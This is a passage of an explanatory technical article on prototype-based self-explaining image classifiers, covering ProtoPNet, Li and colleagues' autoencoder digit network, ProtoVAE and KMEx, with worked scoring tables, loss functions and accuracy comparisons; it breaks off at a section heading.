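# Prototype layers as self-explaining networks: class prototypes versus patch prototypes

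## What a prototype layer does

A prototype network is a neural network that classifies an input by measuring how closely it resembles a set of learned examples, called prototypes. The network uses weighted sums of these similarity scores to choose the class. The same scores, shown to a user beside pictures of the prototypes, explain the decision in the form "this looks like that". An ordinary deep network returns only a label and a probability, so a user who must act on them, such as a radiologist, has nothing further to check.

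Later prototype layers follow two designs from researchers at Duke University. In *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes* (2017), Li, Liu and colleagues compared whole images of handwritten digits with whole prototype digits. In *This Looks Like That* (2018), Chen, Li and colleagues introduced ProtoPNet, which compares parts of bird photographs with prototypical parts.

### From image to label

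An encoder, which is a deep network, turns the image into numbers called the latent representation. The prototype layer measures the distance between that representation and each prototype, which is a list of numbers of the same kind. A final layer computes a weighted sum of these distances for each class, and a function called softmax converts the sums into probabilities that add up to one.

Suppose a network has to tell 4s from 9s using three prototypes: a 4 with a closed top, a 4 with an open top, and a 9. Its encoder reduces each image to two numbers, the coordinates of a point on a plane. A new digit, a 4 whose top nearly closes, is at (2, 1). The closed-top 4 is at (2, 1.5), the open-top 4 at (0, 1), and the 9 at (3, 1).

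The layer takes the squared distance $d^2$ from the new digit to each prototype and turns it into a similarity score. Chen and colleagues use

$$s = \log\frac{d^2 + 1}{d^2 + \epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that keeps the score finite when the distance is zero. The score is high for a close match and sinks towards zero as the distance grows. For the weights, the example borrows the values with which Chen and colleagues start training: 1 between a prototype and its own class, −0.5 between a prototype and any other class.

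| Prototype | Squared distance | Similarity score | Contribution to "4" | Contribution to "9" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-top 4 | 0.25 | 1.61 | 1.61 | −0.80 |
| Open-top 4 | 4 | 0.22 | 0.22 | −0.11 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.69 | −0.35 | 0.69 |
| Total | | | 1.48 | −0.22 |

Softmax turns totals of 1.48 and −0.22 into probabilities of about 85% for "4" and 15% for "9". The table lists the scores the network used, so a reader can see that the closed-top 4 contributed most to the answer and that some resemblance to a 9 counted against it.

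Designs differ in the details. Li and colleagues skip the similarity score and feed the squared distances straight into the weighted sum, with weights that the network learns. The sign of the weights also varies. *This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, describes ProtoPNet's final weights as constrained to be positive, but this does not fit the −0.5 in the original paper, where resemblance to one species can count as evidence against another. The general outline has lasted, and *Beyond $L_2$* (2026) still describes the standard model as an encoder, one similarity per prototype and a linear layer, with the highest-scoring class as the answer.

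### Whole inputs and patches, one class or several

The digits in the example are whole-input prototypes because the layer compares each of them only once, with the representation of the complete image. A whole-input prototype is a class prototype if it represents a class or a variety within one, as the open-top 4 does.

A patch prototype needs an encoder that keeps the spatial layout of the image. In ProtoPNet, a bird photograph of 224 by 224 pixels becomes a latent grid of 7 by 7 cells, each holding a vector of 128, 256 or 512 numbers, depending on the version. The prototype is the size of one cell. The layer compares it with all 49 cells, which gives an activation map of 49 similarity scores, and passes on only the highest. This score measures how strongly something like the prototype appears anywhere in the image. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a photograph of a clay-coloured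 sparrow scores 3.954 against a prototype of that species' head and 1.447 against the head of a Brewer's sparrow. The remaining arithmetic is the same as for whole inputs. The activation map shows the user where the best match is, but its position does not affect the class total.

Both patch prototypes and whole-input prototypes can belong to one class or be shared among several. ProtoPNet assigns ten patch prototypes to each of 200 bird species, for a total of 2,000. A later network, ProtoPool, also uses patch prototypes, but Elhadri and colleagues describe it as drawing them from a pool that all classes share. *ProtoVAE* (Gautam, Boubekki and colleagues, 2022) uses whole-input prototypes and assigns five or ten to each class. Li and colleagues gave their digit network 15 whole-input prototypes for ten digits without assigning any to a particular digit; the learned weights show afterwards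 which digit each one represents.

The terms used in the literature can be confusing. A prototype of a sparrow's head is a patch prototype, not a class prototype, even though it belongs to a class. Elhadri and colleagues note that, strictly, a prototype represents a whole object and a prototypical part represents a piece of one, but they call the parts "prototypes" for brevity.

### Where the idea comes from

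Case-based reasoning, a much older branch of artificial intelligence, solves a new problem by looking up the solutions to similar past ones. People do this too. *The Bayesian Case Model* (Kim, Rudin and Shah, 2015) cites studies of experienced fire officers, who match a new fire to a typical case and take the action that usually works for it.

The simplest program of this kind is the nearest-neighbour classifier, which finds the few training examples closest to the new input and returns their majority label. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) note in *Interpretable Machine Learning* that this can require many distance computations, and that the nearest neighbours may be poor explanations because they are not typical of their class. Prototype classifiers address both problems by keeping a small set of typical cases. In learning vector quantization, one of the earliest such methods, each training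 example moves the nearest prototype closer to itself if the two share a class and further away if they do not. Later methods select prototypes from the training examples by solving an optimization problem.

The Bayesian Case Model sorts data into clusters and describes each by one real observation. It also identifies the features that make that observation typical, an addition that matters for the patch networks. In Kim and colleagues' example of cartoon faces, the prototype of one cluster is a green square face, with a note that the colour and shape matter but the eyes and mouth do not. In an experiment, participants who saw such prototypes did significantly better at a task that required them to understand the clusters than participants who saw the output of a standard method, which describes clusters through probability distributions. This is good evidence that examples work as explanations,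 but only for data whose features already have names, unlike the pixels of a photograph.

Rudin and colleagues also explain why one might compare parts. Half of a strawberry cheesecake recipe resembles a plain cheesecake recipe and the other half resembles a strawberry pancake recipe, but no single past recipe matches all of it. Similarly, different parts of an image often resemble parts of different past images.

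The neural network adds a learned measure of distance to this tradition. Distance between raw pixels is a poor measure of similarity, since shifting a digit slightly to one side changes a large share of its pixels. An encoder can learn a space in which plain distance does reflect similarity. But nobody can check that distance by looking at the two images, as they could with the features of a cartoon face.

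Another family of models has almost the same name. Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, wanted a classifier that copes with new classes after seeing only a handful of examples of each. Their prototype for class $k$ is the average of the encoded examples of that class,

$$c_k = \frac{1}{|S_k|}\sum_{(x_i,\,y_i)\in S_k} f(x_i)$$

where $S_k$ is the set of labelled examples and $f$ the encoder. A new input goes to the class with the nearest average. This decision rule is identical to a special case of the digit network, the one with a single prototype per class and a fixed weight of −1 on its distance. The difference lies in where the prototypes come from. Li and colleagues train theirs to lie close to real encoded images, because people have to look at them. An average carries no such requirement: halfway between an open-top 4 and a closed-top 4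 there may be no digit that anyone would write. For few-shot classification that does no harm, since the average only has to separate the classes.

### What "self-explaining" claims

The usual alternative is to train a network for accuracy alone and explain it afterwards. For image classifiers, these post-hoc explanations are often heatmaps, which colour the pixels that seem to have mattered most, as estimated from the network's gradients or by covering parts of the image and recording how the output changes. Li and colleagues object that this is a second modelling effort with its own assumptions. It can produce several convincing but conflicting accounts of one decision, none of them correct. Heatmaps also show only which parts of the image mattered. Chen and colleagues make this criticism even of attention maps, which some networks compute while classifying, because they show which region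 the network used but no past case that the region resembles.

A self-explaining network displays quantities that it uses in its own computation. Li and colleagues call its explanations "loyal to what the network actually computes", and the scoring sheet above shows what this means. Removing the closed-top 4 lowers the score for "4" to −0.13, raises the score for "9" to 0.58, and changes the label. The remaining rows are enough to calculate this result exactly.

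Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, gave the term a formal definition. A self-explaining model, SENN for short when a neural network supplies the relevances, has the form

$$f(x) = g\big(\theta_1(x)h_1(x), \ldots, \theta_k(x)h_k(x)\big)$$

Each $h_i(x)$ is the degree to which a concept is present in the input, and each $\theta_i(x)$ is the relevance of that concept. The function $g$ combines the products $\theta_i(x)h_i(x)$, in the simplest case by adding them. The explanation is the list of pairs $(h_i, \theta_i)$. Each product must contribute separately to the result, and increasing a product must never lower the result. The relevances may change from input to input, but only a little between inputs with similar concept values. The concepts must be few and interpretable.

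Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola list distance to a prototype as one possible concept, and the class totals of a prototype network fit their formula with the final-layer weights as relevances. Those weights are the same for every input, so the condition on relevances holds trivially, although the similarity scores can still jump when the pixels change slightly. Fitting the formula does not ensure that the last two conditions hold. A score may mean little to a person, and 2,000 prototypes are many, even if only ten of them represent any one species.

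Gautam and colleagues distilled demands of this kind into three properties of a self-explaining model:

- It is transparent if it performs its task with its concepts, without leaning on a complex black-box model, and if people can view those concepts in the input space, for example as images.
- It is diverse if its concepts represent non-overlapping information in the latent space.
- It is trustworthy if it performs as well as the closest black-box model, if similar images yield similar explanations, and if the explanations represent the real contribution of the input features to the prediction.

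The ProtoVAE paper compares six models on transparency, diversity and trustworthiness, and credits only ProtoVAE with all three. It rates ProtoPNet as transparent but neither diverse nor trustworthy. It rates SENN as diverse and trustworthy but only roughly transparent, because SENN uses training examples as proxies for its concepts. The ranking deserves some caution because the same people chose the criteria and built ProtoVAE. "Trustworthy" also combines predictive accuracy with explanation quality, and a model can have one without the other. The criteria are still useful for evaluating a prototype network.

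The claim to be self-explaining applies to the scoring but not to the encoder. It is unclear why the encoder places one bird's head near another, and whether the picture beside a score shows what produced that score. Critics have raised both points. Rudin and colleagues say that interpretability, even when it works, lets people decide whether to trust a model but does not itself create trust.

### The field and its test data

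Elhadri and colleagues started with the 1,395 papers that cite ProtoPNet and kept 53 from leading venues between 2019 and 2025. Of these, 42 deal with images, four with sequences and two with text; graphs, sound, video and two mixed forms account for one each. Forty-five propose or apply methods, and only three are analysis papers. Elhadri and colleagues conclude that part-prototype models have not become a competitive alternative to post-hoc explanation, mainly because of the quality and number of the prototypes that the models learn. This is an expert judgement, not a count of systems in use, and the survey leaves out networks with whole-input prototypes. The number of papers rose until 2023 and then fell, which may reflect stalled research or just the search method.

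*This Looks Distinctly Like That* (2026) presents prototype networks as the remedy for post-hoc explanations, which it describes as inherently unfaithful, and lists applications in medical diagnosis, language and time series. It also reports that unconstrained prototypes cluster on the single most informative region of the image, which is another form of the quality problem described in the survey.

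The experiments often use two collections of photographs because their classes differ in small parts. CUB-200-2011, which Caltech distributes, has 11,788 images of 200 kinds of bird, each marked with the positions of 15 body parts. *3D Object Representations for Fine-Grained Categorization* (Krause, Stark and colleagues, 2013) introduced Stanford Cars and described it as 16,185 images of 197 car models, though the version in TensorFlow's catalogue has 196 classes. The bird set comes with a warning that some of its images also appear in ImageNet, the large photo collection commonly used to pretrain encoders, including ProtoPNet's. An encoder may therefore have seen some of the test birds before, and accuracy figures on CUB-200-2011 may be somewhat too high.

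## Building a classifier on whole-input prototypes

A whole-input network has to learn a latent space in which images of the same class lie close together. It also has to turn the prototypes in that space into images, because users can't interpret them otherwise. Li and colleagues did both with an autoencoder, a pair of networks trained together. The encoder compresses an image into a short code, and the decoder reconstructs the image from that code alone.

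### The digit network step by step

Li and colleagues tried the design first on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits in which every image has 28 by 28 grey pixels. The network classifies a digit in three steps:

1. The encoder's four convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image, reduce 784 pixels to a grid of 2 by 2 cells with ten numbers in each. The network strings these out into a code $z$ of 40 numbers, all between 0 and 1.
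2. The prototype layer holds 15 prototypes $p_1, \ldots, p_{15}$, each also a list of 40 numbers, and computes the squared distance $\|z - p_j\|^2$ to every one of them.
3. A weight matrix $W$, with one row per digit and one column per prototype, turns the 15 squared distances into ten class totals, $v_k = \sum_j W_{kj}\|z - p_j\|^2$, which then go through softmax.

Flattening the grid before any comparison is what makes these whole-input prototypes.

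The decoder is not used in these steps. It mirrors the encoder, and during training it learns to redraw digits from their codes. A prototype has the same format as a code, so the trained decoder can draw it too, and users see that drawing. The decoder redraws digits well, with an average squared error of 4.22 per digit, or a typical error of about 0.07 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Four terms in the loss

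The loss is the quantity that training lowers. Here it has four terms:

$$L = E + \lambda R + \lambda_1 R_1 + \lambda_2 R_2$$

$E$ is the cross-entropy, a standard penalty that grows as the network gives the correct digit a lower probability. $R$ is the average squared difference between each image and its redrawing. The remaining two terms tie the prototypes to the data:

$$R_1 = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\min_i \|p_j - f(x_i)\|^2 \qquad R_2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_j \|f(x_i) - p_j\|^2$$

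Here $f(x_i)$ is the code of training image $x_i$, $m$ is the number of prototypes and $n$ is the number of images. $R_1$ measures how far each prototype lies from the nearest encoded image, so lowering it pulls every prototype towards the code of a real image. This matters because the decoder is trained only on the codes of real images and may produce a meaningless picture from a point far from all of them. $R_2$ measures how far each image's code lies from its nearest prototype, so lowering it spreads the prototypes out until every image has one close by.

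Neither $R_1$ nor $R_2$ uses the labels, so only $E$ keeps a 4 away from the prototypes of a 9. Li and colleagues set all three weights $\lambda$ to 0.05 and trained the whole network at once. To compute $R_1$, they searched for the nearest image only within the current batch of 250, since searching the full training set at every step would take too long.

Li and colleagues tested the two terms, $R_1$ and $R_2$, on computer-rendered cars. Each car appears from 11 angles, between −75° and 75° in steps of 15°, and the network has to identify the angle. With both terms in the loss, the 11 decoded prototypes look like cars. Without $R_1$, or without both terms, they no longer look like real images. When only $R_2$ was removed, the prototypes failed to cover the data and some were near-duplicates. Li and colleagues judged all this by eye, but the result is what one would expect from the formulas.

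All the car prototypes have the same "average" colour. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the network has learned that colour is irrelevant to the angle. They may be right, but minimising $R_2$ alone also favours this outcome. $R_2$ is the quantity minimised by k-means, a common clustering method that places each centre at the mean of its cluster. A prototype that has to lie near 169 cars of every colour will tend towards an intermediate colour.

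The accuracy figures are of historical interest because they come from small networks on small images. On MNIST, the prototype network reached 99.22%, against 99.23% for an ordinary convolutional network of similar size. On the cars, it reached 93.5%, against 94.2%. Each gap is a single image, since the test sets contained 10,000 digits and 154 cars. On Fashion-MNIST, which contains small grey pictures of clothes, it reached 89.95%, within the 87.6–92.5% range of comparable ordinary networks. The prototype layer therefore barely reduced accuracy on easy data, but these results are little evidence of how it would perform on hard data.

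### Working a 6 through the weights

Li and colleagues published the full weight matrix and the distances for one test image, a handwritten 6. Three of the 15 prototypes decode to 6s with slightly different loops and slants, and these three are the nearest to the test digit. Multiplying the distances by the weights gives the class totals, which the table shows for "6", the runner-up "0", and "9".

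| Prototype | Squared distance | Contribution to "6" | Contribution to "0" | Contribution to "9" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, loop ending at the bottom | 0.29 | −3.22 | −1.60 | 0.36 |
| 6, loop ending at the side | 0.41 | −4.33 | 0.23 | 1.66 |
| 6, closest match | 0.15 | −1.68 | −0.03 | 0.11 |
| 0 | 0.70 | 1.27 | −17.96 | −1.24 |
| 9 | 1.47 | 6.47 | 4.17 | −26.61 |
| Ten others | 0.88 to 1.69 | 25.83 | 25.37 | 13.66 |
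| Total (from unrounded figures) | | 24.33 | 10.18 | −12.06 |

Softmax turns a lead of 14 into near certainty, and Li and colleagues report a probability of 99.99% for "6".

Each 6 prototype has a weight of about −11 for the class "6", so it lowers that class's total. The network multiplies weights by distances, which are small for a good match, so a large negative weight between a prototype and its own digit penalizes that class when the input is far from the prototype. These penalties total 9.2 for "6", compared with 18.0 for "0", 26.6 for "9" and 34.7 for "7", which leaves "6" with the highest score.

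### Is it a 6 "because it looks like this 6"?

The closest 6 contributes −1.68 to the score for "6", whereas a reader of that sentence would expect a matching prototype to raise the score. Deleting all three 6 prototypes would raise the total for "6" to 33.6 and widen its lead over "0" from 14 to 22. The largest positive contribution to "6" comes from a 9, at a distance of 1.47. Ranking the prototypes by contribution and showing a user the top one would therefore present a picture of a 9 as the main reason for the answer "6".

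Yet the resemblance does matter. If the digit lay at a squared distance of 1.4 from each of the three 6s, with its other twelve distances unchanged, the total for "6" would drop to about −12.5 and the network would answer "8". The sentence is therefore right about the image, which had to be close to the 6s to get this label, but misleading about how the prototypes add up to a decision. It would be more accurate to say that the digit is a 6 because it lies too far from the prototypes of every other digit and not too far from those of 6.

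These contributions are meaningful only when compared between classes, because softmax depends only on the differences between totals. The distant 9 adds 6.47 to "6" but also 6.41 to "5", so it barely helps separate the two. Its main effect is to rule out "9". An accurate scoring sheet for this network would have to show two classes side by side.

In the worked example, $R_2$ ensures that a nearby prototype exists, but the weight matrix still uses all 15 prototypes, and the far ones produce the largest numbers. The example therefore only partly supports Li and colleagues' argument that $R_2$ keeps the explanations faithful by forcing the network to use nearby prototypes.

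One prototype decodes to a 2, but its most negative weight is for "7" (−4.82), followed by "8" (−4.14) and "2" (−2.69). Li and colleagues describe it as shared by the three digits and point out that the 2 resembles a 7 if its tail is covered and an 8 if its two ends are joined. For the other 14 prototypes, the most negative weight belongs to the digit in the picture. A user who saw only the picture of this 2 would connect it with the wrong digit, so the picture should be shown with its weights.

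The simplest solution is to fix the weights in advance. If each prototype belongs to one class and the nearest prototype determines the predicted class, "it looks like this 6" fully describes the last step. However, the network can then no longer learn prototypes shared between classes or weigh several matches against each other.

### Why decoded prototypes fail on photographs

Chen and colleagues report that the decoder does not produce realistic prototypes when the training data are natural images. Digits are easier to decode because they are centred on a plain background, and two 6s in the same handwriting differ so little that their average still looks like a 6. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers, most of which describe background, lighting and pose, and a short code cannot hold them all. When many photographs have nearly the same code, the decoder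 minimises squared error by drawing their average, which is a blur if the photographs show birds in different poses.

The terms of the loss also conflict. The encoder can discard the branch that a bird sits on and still classify the bird well, but it has to keep the branch for the decoder to reconstruct the photograph. Chen and colleagues removed the decoder and say that this made training easier and improved both accuracy and explanations, which is consistent with such a conflict.

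Even on simple images such as Fashion-MNIST, the decoded prototypes lose details such as stripes, collars and texture. Li and colleagues conclude that a garment's outline is more useful to the network than its details. The decoded images alone cannot establish this, because a detail may also be missing if the prototype averages over many garments or the decoder cannot draw it.

### ProtoVAE: a decoder with more practice

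*ProtoVAE*, the whole-input model of Gautam and colleagues, keeps the decoder and aims to make it more reliable by replacing the ordinary autoencoder with a variational one. A variational encoder maps each image to a distribution with mean $\mu$ and spread $\sigma$, rather than to a single point, and the network draws a random point $z$ from that distribution at each training step. The decoder is therefore trained on points near each image's code as well as on the code itself. This helps it decode prototypes, which usually don't coincide with the code of any image.

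The network compares $z$ with the prototypes and, like ProtoPNet, passes logarithmic similarity scores to a linear layer. Because the layer receives similarities rather than distances, a positive weight means that resemblance to a prototype is evidence for a class, which removes the reversal seen in the digit network. However, the layer does not use the prototypes' class assignments, so it can still weight a prototype in an unexpected way.

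The loss is the sum of three terms, $L_{\text{pred}} + L_{\text{orth}} + L_{\text{VAE}}$. $L_{\text{pred}}$ is again the cross-entropy. The orthonormality term keeps the prototypes of one class apart:

$$L_{\text{orth}} = \sum_{k}\big\|\bar\Phi_k^{\top}\bar\Phi_k - I\big\|_F^2$$

The columns of $\bar\Phi_k$ are the prototypes of class $k$ minus their mean, and the product $\bar\Phi_k^{\top}\bar\Phi_k$ contains the inner products of every pair of columns. The term penalises differences between this product and the identity matrix $I$, which it would equal if the columns were perpendicular and had length one. The term can never reach zero, because nonzero columns that sum to zero cannot all be perpendicular. It is smallest when the prototypes of a class are all the same distance from one another.

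$L_{\text{VAE}}$ trains the decoder and ties the images to the prototypes:

$$L_{\text{VAE}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\Big[\|x_i - \hat{x}_i\|^2 + \sum_{j} w_{ij}\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\mathcal{N}(\mu_i,\sigma_i)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(\phi_j, I)\big)\Big]$$

The first part is the redrawing error between the image $x_i$ and its reconstruction $\hat{x}_i$. In the second part, $j$ runs over the prototypes $\phi_j$ of the image's own class. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much the image's cloud differs from a standard cloud centred on a prototype. It grows with the squared distance between the two centres and as the image's cloud shrinks towards a point. Each weight $w_{ij}$ is a prototype's share of the similarity scores, so the most similar prototype has the most influence. Like $R_2$, this part draws each image towards prototypes, but it improves on $R_2$ by using only prototypes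 of the right class.

Gautam and colleagues compared ProtoVAE with an ordinary classifier built on the same small encoder, averaging accuracy over four runs. ProtoVAE scored 99.4% against 99.2% on MNIST, 91.9% against 91.5% on Fashion-MNIST, 84.6% against 83.9% on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes), and 87.5% against 86.7% on QuickDraw (doodles). On SVHN (photographed house numbers), it was 0.1 points behind, well within the variation between runs, although the paper reports better performance on all its datasets. ProtoVAE also beat ProtoPNet on all five. A larger encoder did not always help, as accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 80.5% with ResNet-18, a standard deeper network.

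They also removed parts of the loss and retrained on MNIST:

| Loss | Accuracy on MNIST |
|---|---|
| Complete | 99.4% |
| Without the orthonormality term | 99.2% |
| Without the divergence term | 58.8% |
| Without both | 98.9% |

Without the orthonormality term, the prototypes of a class collapse onto its centre. This lowers accuracy by 0.2 points, so a builder who monitors nothing else could easily miss it. The 58.8% is harder to interpret, since removing both terms lowers accuracy far less than removing the divergence alone. This is probably because the orthonormality term still determines how the prototypes are arranged, while no term keeps the images near them. Results with only the divergence removed also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 10.7 points.

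The decoded prototypes are clear for digits and clothes. For house numbers they show a single digit, although many of the photographs contain several. For CIFAR-10 they are blurred. Gautam and colleagues see some merit in the blur, since it represents the average of a group of images better than a sharp picture of one member. But a user still has to recognise the picture, and with three prototypes per class the researchers found it hard to tell that the automobile prototypes were cars. Using twenty per class or giving more weight to reconstructing the images in training made the pictures sharper. However, a ResNet-18 version trained with more of that weight for clearer house numbers was less accurate, at 91.2% against 92.2% for the standard one. The researchers acknowledge that the explanations can only be as good as the decoder.

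Gautam and colleagues also trained ProtoVAE on larger photographs. It learned to distinguish men from women in CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, at 224 by 224 pixels. It reached 98.2% accuracy, and its 20 prototypes per class show differences in hair, age and smile, with blurred outlines. Portraits suit the method unusually well because a face fills most of each picture, in roughly the same position. One male prototype lies among the encoded images of women. Gautam and colleagues suspect that it helps the model with long-haired men, whom no other male prototype represents. Its label alone would not reveal such a role, as with the 2 that also serves 7 and 8.

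### KMEx: prototypes for a network that already exists

Both designs so far require a builder to train a special network from the start. Gautam, Boubekki and colleagues (2023), in *Prototypical Self-Explainable Models Without Re-training*, leave a trained classifier's encoder as it is and change only what comes after it. Their method, KMEx (short for K-Means Explainer), has two steps:

1. Encode the training images and run k-means separately on each class. K-means assigns every point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats. The final centres are the prototypes.
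2. Discard the old final layer and give each new image the class of its nearest prototype.

KMEx predicts the class of the nearest prototype, so "it looks like this one" describes the decision completely, without weights or penalties. It also has no decoder to train. In effect, it minimises $R_2$ within each class after the encoder is fixed.

The table compares three models on seven datasets, with results averaged over five runs. ResNet34 is the ordinary classifier that supplies KMEx's encoder. STL-10 contains photographs somewhat larger than those in CIFAR-10.

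| Dataset | ResNet34 | KMEx | ProtoVAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.4% | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 92.4% | 92.3% | 92.7% |
| SVHN | 92.6% | 92.4% | 93.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.6% | 85.3% | 83.0% |
| STL-10 | 91.8% | 91.9% | 85.6% |
| QuickDraw | 86.5% | 86.6% | 85.1% |
| CelebA | 98.5% | 98.3% | 98.6% |

KMEx's accuracy stays within 0.3 points of the original network's on every dataset. In a preliminary test on 200 bird species, it reached 78.4%, compared with 78.6% for the original network, so the method is not limited to problems with few classes. ProtoVAE does well on some datasets but loses six points on STL-10. Its results also come from different encoders, because it failed to converge on certain datasets with a larger one. Gautam and colleagues used ResNet34 for STL-10, QuickDraw and CelebA, and kept the original small encoders for the rest.

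KMEx also trains much faster, taking 3,975 seconds for full training on CelebA, against 44,857 for ProtoVAE on the same hardware. But its accuracy can depend heavily on the clustering method. Switching to bisecting k-means, which repeatedly splits the data in two, reduced accuracy on QuickDraw from 86.6% to 26.4%.

KMEx's good results depend on the original network having already separated the classes well enough to tell them apart by distance to a centre. KMEx leaves the encoder unchanged, so it inherits the encoder's flaws, including any shortcut the encoder has learned. It also doesn't explain the original classifier, because it is a new model with its own predictions and can make different mistakes even when its accuracy is the same.

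The KMEx paper also counts "ghosted" prototypes, meaning those that are never the nearest prototype to any training image. KMEx had none on any of the seven datasets. ProtoVAE had hardly any on the four datasets with small encoders, but 64% of its prototypes were ghosted on STL-10, 56% on QuickDraw and 34% on CelebA. A user who browses such a model's prototypes gets a false picture of what it relies on. However, ProtoVAE's linear layer adds up all the scores, so a ghosted prototype can still contribute slightly, contrary to Gautam and colleagues' claim that the classifier never uses these prototypes.

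The weak point of KMEx is that users don't see the actual prototypes. Each prototype is a k-means centre, an average that can't be turned into an image without a decoder, so KMEx displays the nearest training image instead. Gautam and colleagues argue that a centre is unlikely to lie far from real data, but the network still measures distance to the centre, not to the image shown. The ProtoVAE paper marked SENN down on transparency for the same substitution. A builder who wants the displayed image to be the prototype itself can use k-medoids, a variant of k-means in which every centre has to be a real example.

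## Building a classifier on patch prototypes

ProtoPNet, the patch-based network of Chen and colleagues, applies the k-medoids principle to parts of images. By the end of training, every prototype is an exact copy of one latent patch from a training photograph. The network can therefore display each prototype as a piece of that photograph, without a decoder.

### From photograph to similarity scores

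The encoder begins with the convolutional layers of a pretrained image network, such as VGG-19, ResNet-34 or DenseNet-121. Two more convolutional layers then process each cell of the latent grid separately. The last one ends in a sigmoid, which maps every number to between 0 and 1. With 128 numbers per cell, the squared distance between a cell and a prototype therefore cannot exceed 128.

For each bird photograph, the prototype layer compares 2,000 prototypes with 49 cells, which makes 98,000 distances. *Similarity or distance?*, a question on the forum of the PyTorch software library, quotes the code for this step. It relies on the expansion

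$$\|z - p\|^2 = \|z\|^2 - 2\,z\cdot p + \|p\|^2$$

where $z$ is the vector in one cell and $p$ is a prototype. The products $z\cdot p$ come from an ordinary convolution with the prototypes as filters, which graphics processors compute quickly. The person who posted the question suspected that this convolution measures similarity instead of distance. It does on its own, but the other two terms turn the result into a distance.

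The layer converts each squared distance $d^2$ into a score with the formula used earlier for the 4s and 9s, $s = \log\frac{d^2+1}{d^2+\epsilon}$. The formula does not specify a value for $\epsilon$. If $\epsilon$ is 0.0001, the scores that Chen and colleagues print for their bird photographs correspond to the following distances.

| Comparison | Similarity score | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|
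| Exact match | 9.21 | 0 |
| Red-bellied woodpecker, head | 6.499 | 0.0014 |
| Red-bellied woodpecker, wing | 4.392 | 0.012 |
| Clay-coloured sparrow against its own species' head | 3.954 | 0.02 |
| The same sparrow against a Brewer's sparrow's head | 1.447 | 0.31 |
| A distant patch, for comparison | 0.05 | 20 |

$\epsilon$ hardly affects the four bird distances, but it determines the ceiling, $\log(1/\epsilon)$. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (2023), which introduces the ProtoPNet variant PixPNet, sets $\epsilon$ to 0.000001, raising the ceiling to 13.8.

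Because of the logarithm, near-exact matches dominate the totals. Reducing the squared distance from 0.012 to 0.0014 adds 2.1 points, about three times as much as reducing it from 100 to 1.

The network passes on only the highest score for each prototype. If four cells lie at squared distances of 2, 0.9, 0.31 and 0.02 from a prototype, their scores are 0.41, 0.75, 1.44 and 3.93, and the network passes on only 3.93. It selects the highest score separately for each prototype, so several prototypes can match the same cell.

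### A woodpecker's scoring sheet

Chen and colleagues describe how their network classifies a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker. The network compares the photograph with all ten prototypes of that species. One prototype comes from the head of a bird in a training photograph, and its best match in the new photograph is also the head, with a score of 6.499. Another comes from a wing and matches the wing, with a score of 4.392. A box on the photograph marks each match, although it is difficult to draw accurately.

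At the starting weight of 1, the head and wing prototypes together contribute 10.89 points, and the other eight add theirs. The network computes totals for the other 199 species in the same way, so a user who wonders why it didn't predict a similar woodpecker also needs that species' score breakdown.

A good match raises the total here, whereas in the digit network it lowered the total of its own class. So "It is a red-bellied woodpecker because its head looks like this head" fairly describes the arithmetic. Deleting the head row would lower the species' total by exactly 6.499 points. Covering the head in the photograph would have a different effect, because the prototype would then contribute its best score from the altered image, which need not be zero.

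Ten rows may also contain fewer than ten separate pieces of evidence. In another example from the paper, the three prototypes nearest to a photograph of a Florida jay all show wings, and the three nearest to a cardinal all show heads. All three NeurIPS 2019 reviewers commented on the number of prototypes per class, and one remarked that people probably look at fewer than ten regions to identify something.

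### Stage one: gradient descent

Training has three stages, which a builder can repeat several times. In the first, gradient descent adjusts the encoder and the prototypes together, while the weights of the final layer stay fixed. The loss adds two costs to the cross-entropy:

$$\text{cross-entropy} + \lambda_1\,\text{Clst} + \lambda_2\,\text{Sep}$$

$$\text{Clst} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{p\,\in P_{y_i}}\ \min_{z}\ \|z - p\|^2 \qquad \text{Sep} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{p\,\notin P_{y_i}}\ \min_{z}\ \|z - p\|^2$$

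Here $P_{y_i}$ is the set of prototypes of the true class of image $i$, and $z$ runs over the latent patches of that image. The cluster cost, Clst, is the smallest distance between any patch and any prototype of the true class. It resembles the term $R_2$ in the digit network, but it compares patches and uses the labels. The separation cost, Sep, is minus the corresponding distance for prototypes of the wrong classes, so lowering it increases that distance.

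Suppose the two prototypes in the sparrow example are the closest one from the right class and the closest one from any wrong class. The photograph then adds 0.02 to the sum in Clst and −0.31 to the sum in Sep. Training lowers both terms by moving the nearest patch towards the clay-coloured sparrow's head and away from the Brewer's sparrow's head.

The cluster cost prepares for the second stage, which moves every prototype to a real latent patch. This move does less damage if such a patch is already close by. The separation cost penalizes prototypes that represent something common to many species, such as a branch. A branch prototype assigned to the clay-coloured sparrow would closely match patches in photographs of other species, and each match would increase the cost.

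It is less clear how much the two costs contribute to accuracy. PixPNet sets both weights to zero and compares vectors by angle instead of distance. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* reports that, with a VGG-19 encoder, it reaches 86.4% accuracy on uncropped photographs from Stanford Cars, compared with 87.4% for ProtoPNet on cropped ones. A network can evidently classify well without the two costs. However, these results do not show that PixPNet's prototypes are as distinctive as ProtoPNet's, and the networks differ in several other ways.

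*A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications* (2026) still uses the cluster cost and the same similarity formula, but compares each prototype with one fixed group of input features instead of searching a grid. Unlike ProtoPNet, it also limits how fast the encoder's output can change with its input.

### Why the first stage fixes the final weights

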